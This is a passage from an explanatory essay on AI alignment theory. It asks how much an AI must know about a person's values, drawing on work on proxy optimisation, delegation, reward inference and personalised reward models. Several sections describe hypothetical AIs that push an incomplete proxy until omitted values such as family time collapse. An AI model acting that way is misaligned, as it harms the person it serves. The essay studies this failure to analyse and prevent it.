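Part of Wyeth's theorem looks easy and is close to true by definition. If an AI always chose what Ana would want, we could offer it pairs of outcomes and recover her preferences from its choices, much as we recovered her signing rate from the bets. This would give us a list of her preferences, but not a model of her mind.

A useful theorem would have to assume that the agent is aligned, not merely competent, so that the fraudster's program doesn't meet its conditions. One approach would be to vary the principal the way Richens and colleagues vary the goal. The agent would have to serve Ana well, then her brother, then thousands of other people who want different things, and the theorem would show how much the agent must have learned about each.

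The theorem would also have to account for agents that can ask for instructions. In the proof by Richens and colleagues, the agent has to place its bet on the first move and can't consult anyone first. An AI that can phone Ana before every decision could do as she says without containing information about her values. The theorem would therefore have to be about what an AI must already know when it can't reach its principal or has to act before she can answer.

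An AI might judge perfectly which outcomes Ana would prefer without being able to predict how she would word a letter or what she would say to her brother at dinner. An emulation of her could do both. Wyeth would need to show that nobody can judge all her preferences correctly without also being able to predict her other behavior, and so far he only suspects this.

Finally, a theorem that supported weak necessity would have to allow for mistakes, because weak necessity is a claim about what is achievable in practice. Richens and colleagues prove a bound on the accuracy of an agent's world model in terms of how well the agent performs. Wyeth needs a similar bound for how well an AI serves a principal. It would establish how rarely an AI can fail Ana without needing a model of her as detailed as an emulation.

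## How much harm does an incomplete picture of someone's values do?

The theorem Wyeth hopes for would limit how often an AI could fail Ana without a detailed model of her, but some failures do more harm than others. An AI that doesn't know her taste in stamps will hardly hurt her, while one that doesn't know about her brother might ruin her relationship with him. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves that, under certain conditions, leaving anything a person cares about out of the AI's objective eventually does unlimited harm. This is probably the strongest formal reason to want a detailed model.

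### One thing left out

In the paper's setting, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and more of each is always better. Resources are limited, so past some point the AI can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The person gives the AI a *proxy*, a reward function that depends on only J of the L attributes, and the AI keeps changing the world until it can't raise the proxy's score any further.

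Suppose Ana is back from the mountains, has ten free hours a week, and lets an AI fill her calendar. She spends *a* hours on freelance work and *b* hours with her brother. Her utility, meaning how good the week is by her own lights, is

U = ln *a* + ln *b*, with *a* + *b* = 10.

The logarithms make each extra hour worth less than the one before. The AI's proxy mentions only *a*.

| Hours of work | Hours with her brother | Ana's utility |
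|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 6 | 4 | 3.18 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.6 |

The first row shows her best possible week. In the last row, she sees her brother for less than four seconds. The final six minutes of extra work do her more harm than the 4.9 hours before them, but the proxy score rises with every minute.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization converges, every attribute left out of the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes.

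That alone need not be a disaster, so their main theorem concerns the size of the loss. For any level of utility, however low, optimising the proxy eventually takes the person down to that level or below if the floor of some unmentioned attribute is low enough. This happens whichever route the AI takes. The result holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when the problem meets a condition called compactness. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction either exceeds the available resources or takes utility below the chosen level. Ana's week meets the condition if we measure the two attributes as ln *a* and ln *b*, which can fall without limit.

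The harm may not show at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's wellbeing. If the system optimises only the first two, overall utility rises, levels off and then falls, and the same happens with any other pair. The same could happen to Ana. If she starts with two hours of work, two with her brother and six wasted, her utility is 1.39, and it climbs to 2.77 as the AI fills the wasted hours with work. It falls only when the AI starts replacing her time with her brother, and by then she may trust the AI.

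### What the result depends on

The loss is unlimited only if there is no effective floor. Suppose Ana's brother insists on an hour every Sunday and the AI can't cancel it. The AI then stops at a split of nine hours and one, with a utility of 2.20, which is well short of her best week but better than the 1.39 she started with. Neth (2026) makes this objection in *Against Proxy Optimization*, and adds that the compactness assumption rules out anyone for whom there is a limit to how bad things can get. Such people can still lose from a bad proxy.

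Neth describes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when something the proxy omits is above its floor today and any achievable state with that thing at its floor would be worse than today. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves the person worse off than when she started, though perhaps not by much. The condition seems to hold for a good deal in Ana's life, since no amount of freelance income would make up for losing her brother or her eyesight. But Neth also points out that these results are about the long run and don't show how soon things go wrong.

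The result also depends on how hard the AI optimises. If an AI that knows nothing about Ana's brother moves one hour from him to work and then stops, her utility falls by only 0.04. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as *quantilizers*, which choose at random from the best-scoring share of the options. If every split of the ten hours is equally likely beforehand, and a quantilizer chooses from the fifth of possible weeks with the most work, Ana's utility averages about 1.89, which is not good but is far above −4.6.

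Hard optimisation is dangerous because it favours options that the agent overvalues by mistake. Cross and colleagues imagine an agent that controls two railway switches. It values three of the four settings exactly as people do, but gives the highest value to the one in which two trains crash. It therefore causes a crash every time, whereas an agent that picked settings at random would cause one a quarter of the time.

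Even a complete list of what Ana cares about might not be enough, because the AI could still get the trade-offs wrong. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but which may still sacrifice satisfaction completely. They prove that if people would hate even one efficient compromise (one where nothing can improve unless something else gets worse), some proxy that includes every attribute will lead an optimiser to choose it. They don't show that training is likely to produce such a proxy.

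Ana's week suggests that ignoring diminishing returns does more harm than getting the weights wrong. The proxy 2*a* + *b* includes time with her brother, but the AI still cuts that time to zero because each hour it moves to work adds a point. The proxy 2 ln *a* + ln *b* also gives work double weight, but it leads to 6.67 hours of work and 3.33 with her brother, for a utility of 3.10, which is close to her best. It does better because it reflects that an extra hour on either activity matters more when she spends few hours on it. That is true of most people and most things they value, so an AI could learn it without studying Ana.

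Finally, the model assumes that the AI can always trade one good thing for another, but in practice good things often depend on each other. A lonely, exhausted Ana would probably earn less, so a weak AI that maximises her income has to look after her to some extent. A more powerful AI might find work she could do while miserable. An omission that is harmless in a weak AI can therefore be disastrous in a stronger one.

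### Counting the information

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make this link between power and knowledge more exact. They ask how many bits of information about a person's preferences a fixed objective must contain if a highly capable AI is to pursue it safely. Under their assumptions,

bits needed ≥ D / *p*.

D is roughly the information needed to pick out an acceptable outcome, so it grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. A capable agent has some chance of being able to bring about any given outcome, averaged over the situations it might face, and *p* is that chance for the outcome that is easiest to reach. The minimum size of the objective is D divided by *p*, because nobody knows in advance which outcomes will be achievable, so the objective has to cover many of them. If D is 20 bits and *p* is one in a million, the objective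 needs at least 20 million bits. For a coding agent that runs a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to specify, and that a plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

The theorem is weakest in assuming that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. If Ana hates one plan to demolish the house, the AI can guess what she will think of another. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the total information needed would still be enormous. But if Ana's preferences all come from her brain, they can't contain more information than her brain does, so they can't be independent across an unlimited number of outcomes. A faithful emulation of her brain would hold all of that information. The theorem therefore gives Wyeth some support, since a very capable AI with a fixed objective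 may need a large share of the information in Ana's brain.

It gives him much less support for other kinds of AI. Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, for any amount of information about the person, however small, some objective containing no more than that amount lets the AI do better than it could with no information, provided there is a suitable limit on how hard the AI pursues it. The limit works as a penalty for straying from a harmless default. Even a crude picture of Ana is therefore useful with the right amount of optimisation, though too much ruins the result.

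### Leaving things alone, and changing the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies of their own, and neither requires the AI to have a full model of the person.

One remedy is to limit the AI's impact by having it leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. Gains on a suitable proxy are then real gains, because nothing else changes. In the week with six wasted hours, the AI would fill those hours with work and stop at a utility of 2.77. It would never learn how much Ana loves her brother, only that it must not change his two hours. But nobody has a list of everything the AI should leave alone. Researchers have tried penalising changes to the world in general, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

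The other remedy is for Ana to keep replacing the proxy. This fails if the AI is wasteful, because it might wreck something she values for a tiny gain in work before she can react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the AI sacrifices things the proxy leaves out only when doing so raises the proxy. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it, which is 1/*a* for Ana's work and 1/*b* for her brother. If she now has two hours of work and eight with her brother, the sensitivities are 0.5 and 0.125. A proxy that includes only work is exactly right for her until she has five hours of each, when she should stop the AI or change its goal.

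With more attributes, Ana would list the ones that currently matter most and revise the list as her life changed. The AI must move slowly enough for her to keep up and not interfere with her revisions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under some further assumptions about the shape of her utility, combining the two remedies leads to the best achievable state. At each step, the proxy includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the AI keeps the others fixed.

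Ana still has to supply the knowledge, though. Neth objects that she would need to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, and people use proxies because they can't do that. His suggestion, "chill optimization", requires less of her. She lets the AI pursue the best proxy she can think of, switches the AI off when her life seems to be getting worse, and tries another proxy. She needs only a rough sense of whether things are improving, but the AI has to let her switch it off. The method also helps only with damage she can notice and stop in time, so it wouldn't save a house that a developer demolished while she was hiking.

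### Delegating some decisions but not all

When Ana can't supervise the AI, she can still decide in advance which decisions to give it. Herrmann and colleagues developed a framework for this based on *value misalignment* (how far the AI's aims differ from hers), *accuracy* (how well its beliefs fit the facts) and *reach* (the range of options and problems it can access). Under this framework, Ana should delegate if she expects the AI's choices on the problems it would face to turn out better for her than her own choices on the problems she would face.

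One illustration of reach uses boxes that each contain a payoff. Everyone knows the possible payoffs, which are equally likely, but not which one is in a given box. A person can open the box and take the payoff, good or bad, or leave it shut and get nothing.

| Box | Possible payoffs | Average if opened | Best choice | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Open | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Either | Both |
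| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Leave shut | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Open | Agent only |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Open | Agent only |

If the principal and the agent are each equally likely to meet any box within their reach, she makes 0.67 on average by herself and 1.90 through him. She should delegate even if he charges her 1 each time, because she still keeps 0.90, which is more than 0.67. Accuracy can also make up for misalignment. An agent who could see inside the first box would refuse the −6 and raise that box's average from 2 to 4.

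If we add a sixth box that costs the principal 20 but pays the agent a private bonus, he will always open it. Her average falls to −1.75 before the fee, so she should no longer let him handle whatever comes up. If she can forbid him to open the sixth box, she should still let him handle the other five. His character and knowledge are the same in both cases, and only the scope of his authority has changed. Handing over *every* decision requires the near-perfect agreement described in the previous section because at least one of all the possible decisions is probably like the sixth box.

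Delegating repeatedly and tracking the results could help Ana find it by trial and error. Herrmann and colleagues warn that this works less well as the stakes rise. Ana can experiment with grocery orders, but she has only one chance to sell the house she got from her mother.

How much an AI needs to know about Ana therefore depends on its scope, meaning how many things it can affect that she cares about, and its force, meaning how hard it pushes and how far it can go before she can stop it. An AI that can't change her brother's hours doesn't need to know what they are worth, and one that can move only a single hour needs to know very little. The superintelligence that concerns Wyeth has enormous scope and force. If it also had a fixed goal and nobody to correct it, even small gaps in its picture of her could be disastrous.

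With a less powerful assistant, Ana can make up for what it doesn't know about her by restricting what it may do. Before she left for the mountains, she could have told it to sell only to someone who would live in the house and pay at least 380,000, and otherwise to wait. The AI could then have accepted the family's offer without knowing what saving the house was worth to her, though she would have had to decide for herself whether she was ready to sell.

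## Do a person's choices reveal their values?

Ana could have set limits on the sale only because she already knew some of what she wanted. Without such instructions, her AI would have to infer her values mostly from a record of what she has done. That record shows that she drives to her mother's house every Sunday, which naturally suggests that she is attached to the place. This inference assumes that Ana mostly does what she wants.

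Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much rests on that assumption. They divide the source of a person's behaviour into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which is whatever turns her wants into actions, including her reasoning, her biases and her slips. Together these produce her policy π, meaning what she would do in every situation:

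p(R) = π

At best, an observer learns how a person would act in every situation (their policy, π). From that, the observer has to infer both what the person values (their reward function, R) and how they turn those values into actions (their planner, p). This is like trying to name two numbers when you know only that they add up to ten.

### Three Anas

Here are three accounts of Ana's Sundays, adapted from their proof.

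| What Ana wants | How she chooses | What she does | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting is worth 1, staying away 0 | Picks the highest score | Visits | Keeping the house |
| Visiting is worth −1, staying away 0 | Picks the lowest score | Visits | Selling it at once |
| Nothing is worth anything | Visits by reflex | Visits | Makes no difference |

The second Ana hates the house and always does what she hates. Nobody would believe this, but no record of her behaviour is evidence against it, because we can extend all three accounts to match what she does in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows her whole policy, so watching her would teach it nothing more.

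Some ambiguities about rewards are harmless. For instance, doubling every score leaves Ana's preferences unchanged. Others disappear once an observer has seen a rational person act in enough different settings. The ambiguity between Ana's reward function and her planner remains, because any reward function fits her behaviour if her planner ignores it. Without some assumption about the planner, whatever the AI does for Ana, it falls short of the best result by at least half the maximum possible amount under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

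### Why the simplest explanation isn't the right one

The usual response to too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, so a shorter program means a simpler explanation. Take any account of Ana, however sensible. A program that contains it can generate her behaviour by applying the planner to the reward, so

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a little.

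The reflex account needs only her behaviour and an instruction to do the same whatever the reward, so

K(reflex, 0) ≤ K(π) + a little.

Together, these points mean that the reflex account is never much longer than the sensible one. The account in which Ana hates the house isn't much longer either, since adding two minus signs to a program for the sensible account produces it.

The size of "a little" depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language that expresses the right account in a single symbol, but only if they already knew the right account. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't make the method work either.

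Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is much longer than the simplest ones, because it contains judgements that aren't in the behaviour. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of a shopper would have to say how much of each price was a mistake, and judgements about that differ between cultures and sometimes within one person. This part of the argument is only qualitative, since nobody has a formal definition of "sensible". The negative result doesn't depend on it, because simplicity wouldn't single out the sensible account even if it were as short as the others.

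People nevertheless work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, which can't be learned from observation alone. These are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. For example, people might assume that others seldom work against all their own goals, or that grief makes them put things off. Such assumptions are about people in general, so an AI could have them before it had any data on Ana. It would need data on her only to find out how far each one applies to her.

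### Looking inside

Knowing how someone reached a decision can help identify their motive when the decision alone doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if he has four tens, and he is betting as though he has them. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and infers from the cards that his hand is probably weaker. Or perhaps she wants to seduce him by letting him win, and infers from his confidence that he has the tens. Calling is rational in both cases, even though the motives are opposite. If we could see that she estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called because it was above a half, we would know that she wanted the money.

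This is a good reason to model Ana's mind as well as her behaviour, and it favours Wyeth. But the Alice example is easy because we know which variable in her program stands for her chance of winning. Someone who had scanned Ana's brain would still have to find out which activity was a desire, which was a belief and which was a bad habit.

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano makes the problem as easy as he can by supposing that we have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to extract any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and he considers even this wide open. The table would perfectly predict what Ana does, including which bad contracts she would sign to get a caller off the line. A more accurate model wouldn't help, because even a perfect one would only let an AI mimic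 her exactly. To do better than Ana, the AI needs to know which parts of her behaviour to throw out. Christiano therefore calls the model of her errors "the main affair", and he doubts that it would be any easier to write down than a complete model of her behaviour.

An emulation has the same limitation, since it reproduces Ana's mistakes without marking them as mistakes. Wyeth could reply that we can ask the emulated Ana, who could look over such a contract when calm and say that she should never have signed it. I think this is a good reply, but Christiano's table also contains that answer, along with what she would say when tired, flattered or frightened. Somebody has to decide that her calm answer should count for more, which is another normative assumption, though a modest one that Ana would probably accept.

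Separating people's values from their errors is easier in narrow domains, where people behave nearly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly accurate. Driving is one such domain, since most drivers are quite good at getting where they want to go. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application of reward inference. It estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Christiano doubts that the approach extends to running a company or designing a city, and selling a dead mother's house is probably closer to those than to driving.

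### Learning the mistakes too

People's errors follow patterns, but developers commonly assume that people choose better options more often and otherwise err at random. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. An AI that attributes the missed deadline to the wrong bias might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can do more of it.

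They tried to have a program learn the bias along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this is impossible without further assumptions, so the method assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and either that she is close to rational or that the program is given what she wants in some of the tasks. The "people" were simulated agents with known biases, moving around small grids in search of rewards. Averaged over all the agents, a program that assumed perfect rationality inferred rewards good enough to earn 67% of the maximum, and one that assumed random errors earned 80%. Learning the bias raised this to about 86% for a program that started by assuming the agents were close to rational, and 90% for one that was given some of the rewards.

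The results for an agent with no biases at all are the most useful here.

| How the program modelled the agent | Moves predicted correctly | Reward earned, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| As an exact rational planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Learned, starting from near-rationality | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learned, with no starting assumption | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The program that best predicted the agent's moves had learned almost nothing useful about the agent's goals. The experiment used toy worlds, and a high prediction score was hard to get because several moves were often equally good. Still, the result is a practical example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, and a reason not to judge an AI's understanding of Ana's values by how well it predicts her choices.

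A correct theory of someone's errors can make it easier to infer her values from her choices. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports simulations in which treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy was sometimes worse than ignoring her behaviour altogether. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength was often much better. Some biased people even revealed more about their values than rational ones, provided that the program had a correct model of the bias. In a driving task with four possible sets of preferences, the most far-sighted driver merged in much the same way whatever she wanted, so her behaviour gave almost no information about which set was hers. The most short-sighted driver's behaviour gave about half the information needed. Similarly, a prudent Ana would mend the roof whether she meant to sell the house or live in it, while an impulsive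 Ana who meant to live there might already have bought curtains, which would suggest that she planned to stay.

This is encouraging, but Chan and colleagues knew the biases because they had programmed them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that any list of biases depends on which ones psychologists happen to have discovered so far. They prefer to assume that people make good use of limited time and brainpower, which would explain many biases at once. A related idea is that apparent mistakes were optimal in the environment people evolved in. Armstrong and Mindermann are wary of it because it treats what evolution selected for as what people value.

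### When the theory of choice is wrong

Recent work describes more ways to get the theory wrong. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies people who don't notice everything that matters to them. Suppose Ana compares three plans for the roof, two at a time. Plan A is best for her, then B, then C. The quotes for B and C have the same layout, so she easily sees that B is better. A's quote is laid out differently and is hard to compare with either.

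| Comparison | How often Ana picks the better plan |
|---|---|
| A or B | 60% |
| A or C | 60% |
| B or C | 88% |

In each comparison, she picks the better plan more often than not. But the standard statistical model, which gives each plan a single score, ranks B first because she picks B over C so consistently. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't fix this. Xing proves that choices alone can't separate what a person values from what she notices and what she picks by default, and that any ranking can fit her choices if we assume suitable defaults.

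Circumstances can mislead an AI in the same way. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, notes that people who seem to prefer staying at home may be there because they have children to look after or lack transport. If Ana never visits the house on weekdays, the reason may be her job rather than how she feels about the house.

Economists face the same difficulty when they model people who choose imperfectly. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) describes three models in which several sets of preferences can fit the same data, even when the data include a person's choices from every possible menu. A stronger theory can remove the ambiguity. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) assumes that two systems of thought contribute to each choice. In its model, adding a new option always improves the odds of the best option relative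 to any other. The option a person chooses least often need not be the one she likes least, but if the theory is true of her, an analyst can recover her preferences from how the odds shift as options are added.

Evidence other than choices can help too. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single answer showed almost nothing about how much closer one bar was, but average response times fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The experiment tested eyesight, not values, so it is only suggestive. But an AI that noticed how long Ana hesitated over the two offers might learn something it couldn't learn from her answer alone.

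### Is there anything there to find?

All of this assumes that Ana has a reward function, even if her mistakes obscure it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of evidence that people partly construct their preferences while answering questions about them. People like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. They also express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. After a choice, they often come to value what they chose more and what they rejected less.

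So the AI might get one answer if it asks Ana which offer she prefers and another if it asks what each is worth to her. Giving an answer might also turn it into her preference. She still has values, though. Kanwal and Tran report that choosing changes preferences mostly when they were weak or uncertain, and that broad values such as security and benevolence are fairly persistent. The wording of a question could change the price at which Ana would sell the house, but it is unlikely to make her want her brother to suffer.

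This is a reason to doubt that we could get the answer from a model, however detailed. A perfect emulation of Ana would be exactly as sensitive to wording as she is. Its advantage is that it could work through the decision as she would, but someone would have to choose the conditions. It might decide to keep the house after a simulated June there with her mother's roses in bloom, or to sell it after a simulated November under a leaking roof, and it would be emulating Ana faithfully in both cases.

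Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating preferences as basic. They use *preferentist* for an approach that describes people as roughly maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, defines rationality as maximising expected utility, and defines alignment with one person as satisfying her preferences (or, with many people, their combined preferences). In their view, people build preferences out of reasons and values, using concepts such as loyalty or disrespect that a ranking leaves out. If Ana prefers the family's offer because a demolition would feel like a betrayal, an AI could use that reason, but not her ranking alone, to guess what she will think of a buyer who plans to gut the interior.

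Behaviour also reflects things other than values. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, observe that someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. Economists and philosophers have tried to correct for this by asking what a person would want with full information, or by discounting choices made under addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that somebody has to decide what counts as full information or as a distorting condition, and can't do so from the preferences themselves. They propose that AI systems represent values in a structured way that includes the reasons for them, but concede that this is still mostly theoretical.

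I find the criticism more convincing than the remedy. Ana can be as wrong about her reasons as about her preferences. She may say she is keeping the house for her brother when the real reason is that she can't face dealing with the boxes. An AI would still have to decide which of her reasons to believe. But reasons give it something to discuss with her, and they apply to new cases better than a list of choices does.

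### Beyond her concepts

A very capable AI might also have options that Ana cannot conceive of. Nobody can give a direct example, so in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines people who serve ants and write memoirs about it. In the first memoir, the people do only what ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters, and never develop the science that would save the colonies from disease. In the second, the people find killing anteaters so satisfying that they farm the animals and release them beside the colonies.

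The seventh memoir comes closest to the informed preferences that Gabriel describes. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences studies what the ants would want if they understood as much as people do. It decides that some would like to travel at nearly the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that could understand it would no longer be much like an ant. If the Council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting on its own idea of what is good for them. Conitzer suggests that aligning a superintelligence really well may require solving every problem in philosophy.

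The argument depends on the gap between the AI and people being as wide as the one between people and ants. Conitzer allows that people could still give useful input if they could follow the AI's reasoning with enough effort and help, though he sees little reason to be confident of this. The gap hardly matters for the sale of a house, but it matters a great deal for the far more capable agents Wyeth has in mind. More data on Ana wouldn't close it, because data can't reveal opinions she doesn't have.

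Brain emulation, which Conitzer leaves out of his discussion, may be the best reply to him. An emulated Ana could spend a thousand simulated years learning what the AI knows, if a human mind can learn it at all, and then say what she thinks. By then she would have changed far more than a month in the house could change her. The Ana who came back from the mountains would have to decide, before anyone started the program, whether to accept the emulation's eventual opinions as her own.

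## How much about a person does preference learning need?

Preference learning, which trains AI systems on people's choices, is a standard part of how developers train chatbots and the main working alternative to modelling someone's mind. Developers use it without having settled what those choices reveal. Personalized versions can adjust to a new user after about fifteen answers, but so far they have mostly learned what kind of reply that user likes.

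### Scoring one reply against another

The usual method shows people two replies to the same request, A and B, and asks which is better. It assumes that each reply has a score, r, and that the gap between the scores sets the odds:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the scores are equal, people choose A half the time. If A scores 1 point higher, this rises to about 73%, and if A scores 3 points higher, to about 95%. The formula assumes that people usually pick what they like better and make more mistakes when the choice is close. The previous section gave reasons to doubt that assumption, but the model is easy to fit to data.

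A reward model is a neural network that learns r. Developers often take a language model and replace its last layer, so that it outputs a score instead of the next word. For each comparison, the training software computes

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen reply) − r(rejected reply))

and nudges the network to make the loss smaller. After enough comparisons, the network can score replies that nobody has rated. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train a chatbot to write replies that score well, or they have it write several replies and send the one with the highest score.

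An ordinary reward model scores a reply the same way for every user. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) imagine a question on which 51% of people prefer one reply and 49% prefer the other. A chatbot that always gives the more popular reply disappoints the same 49% of people, while one that gives each reply as often as people prefer it disappoints everyone about half the time. Training a separate reward model for each person would avoid this, but would typically require thousands of comparisons from each person.

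### A short list of weights

Personal reward models get around this by splitting the work. A large network, shared by all users, turns each reply into a short list of features, φ. Each person then has her own list of weights, w, which says how much she likes or dislikes each feature:

r(reply) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + …

Developers fit the features and the weights together, using comparisons from many people, each labeled with who made it. Recommendation systems use the same method. If people's tastes overlap, a few features can account for most of their answers, even when each person has judged only a few items. For a new user, the features stay fixed and the system learns only her weights.

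Suppose Ana is home again and her AI drafts her letters to the roofer. It uses three features, which are directness, humour and length, and its current weights for her are (1, 0, −0.5). Draft A is one unit more direct than draft B, just as funny, and one unit shorter, so the difference in features is (1, 0, −1). The gap in scores is

1 × 1 + 0 × 0 + (−0.5) × (−1) = 1.5

and σ(1.5) is about 0.82. The AI expects her to choose A 82% of the time.

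Her answer then shifts the weights. The standard rule adds

step size × (outcome − predicted chance of A) × feature difference

where the outcome is 1 if she picks A and 0 if she picks B. With a step size of 1, which is larger than most systems would use, the results are as follows.

| Ana picks | Added to the weights | New weights | New chance of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 × (1, 0, −1) | (1.18, 0, −0.68) | 87% |
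| B | −0.82 × (1, 0, −1) | (0.18, 0, 0.32) | 47% |

The surprising answer changes the weights more than four times as much as the expected one. The weight on humour doesn't change because the drafts are equally funny. The rule changes the weights on directness and length by the same amount, because one answer isn't enough to tell whether she was responding to directness or length.

In most systems, nobody chooses the features or knows in advance what they measure. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the replies that scored highest and lowest on each learned feature and asked it to name the feature, which produced labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". Another approach starts with features that people can read. In *FaST*, Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a questionnaire and had it propose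 20 such features, so a user could at least find out which preferences the system had inferred for her.

### How well a few answers work

Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested their version on synthetic users, who each liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs, allowing 8,192 kinds of user. The researchers didn't tell the system what the properties were. After ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, it correctly predicted about 70% of their preferences. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same comparisons in their prompts, did no better than chance.

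The researchers also tried learning personal weights on top of an ordinary reward model, trained on data that didn't record who gave which answer. This worked no better than ignoring the differences between users. Good features therefore seem to depend on data about how people *differ*, as well as on a lot of data about what they like. The paper's theoretical results also support using many different raters. With a fixed number of raters, its bound on the error never falls to zero, however many answers each rater gives. For a total of 10,000 comparisons, the bound is lower with one answer each from 10,000 people than with 100 answers each from 100 people.

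Real people are harder to predict. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used PRISM, a collection of feedback on chatbots from 1,500 participants in 75 countries. They learned features from 643 of these people and tested the features on another 643, with about four comparisons from each new person. Their method, low-rank reward modelling, correctly predicted 71.0% of the new people's preferences, ten percentage points more than a single shared model. The result did not replicate well when Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same methods on the same collection in *One Adapts to Any*.

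| Correct predictions for new people in PRISM | Bose and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model for everybody | 61.0% | 64.2% |
| Low-rank reward modelling | 71.0% | 63.1% |
| Cai and colleagues' own method | not tested | 65.2% |

Cai and colleagues' method searches for starting weights that a single adjustment can fit to as many people as possible. It uses only two numbers per person and is one percentage point more accurate than the shared model, so most of its accuracy comes from what people have in common. One version predicted only 38% of preferences correctly for the tenth of users it handled worst, which is worse than random guessing. Some of those low scores may be due to bad luck, since each person had only a few test questions.

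Shenfeld and colleagues also asked people to judge the personalised replies. Each of 28 volunteers compared 30 pairs of replies. The system learned the volunteer's preferences from the first 15 pairs. Each of the last 15 paired a reply from GPT-4o, then a leading model, with a version of that reply adapted to the volunteer. The volunteers didn't know about the switch. They preferred the adapted reply 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). GPT-4o's developers had already trained it to please people in general, so this is a real gain, though the sample was small.

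In simulations, the system learned as much from 15 well-chosen comparisons as from more than 40 random ones. Comparisons also worked better than self-description. When language models judged the replies, those based on the weights learned from five answers beat ordinary replies 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% for those based on instructions that PRISM participants had written for a chatbot in their own words.

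### Fifteen bits

A choice between two replies carries at most one bit of information, so a volunteer's 15 answers carried at most 15 bits. Fifteen bits can distinguish at most 32,768 kinds of people, and a computer normally uses 16 bits to store just two letters.

Nearly all the other information the system relied on to please a volunteer came from other people. GPT-4o had learned to write from human text and human ratings. The features came from language models playing 84 invented users, each with two traits, such as a preference for short replies. The models could play these users only because they had been trained on so much writing by real people, so even the synthetic data drew indirectly on human knowledge.

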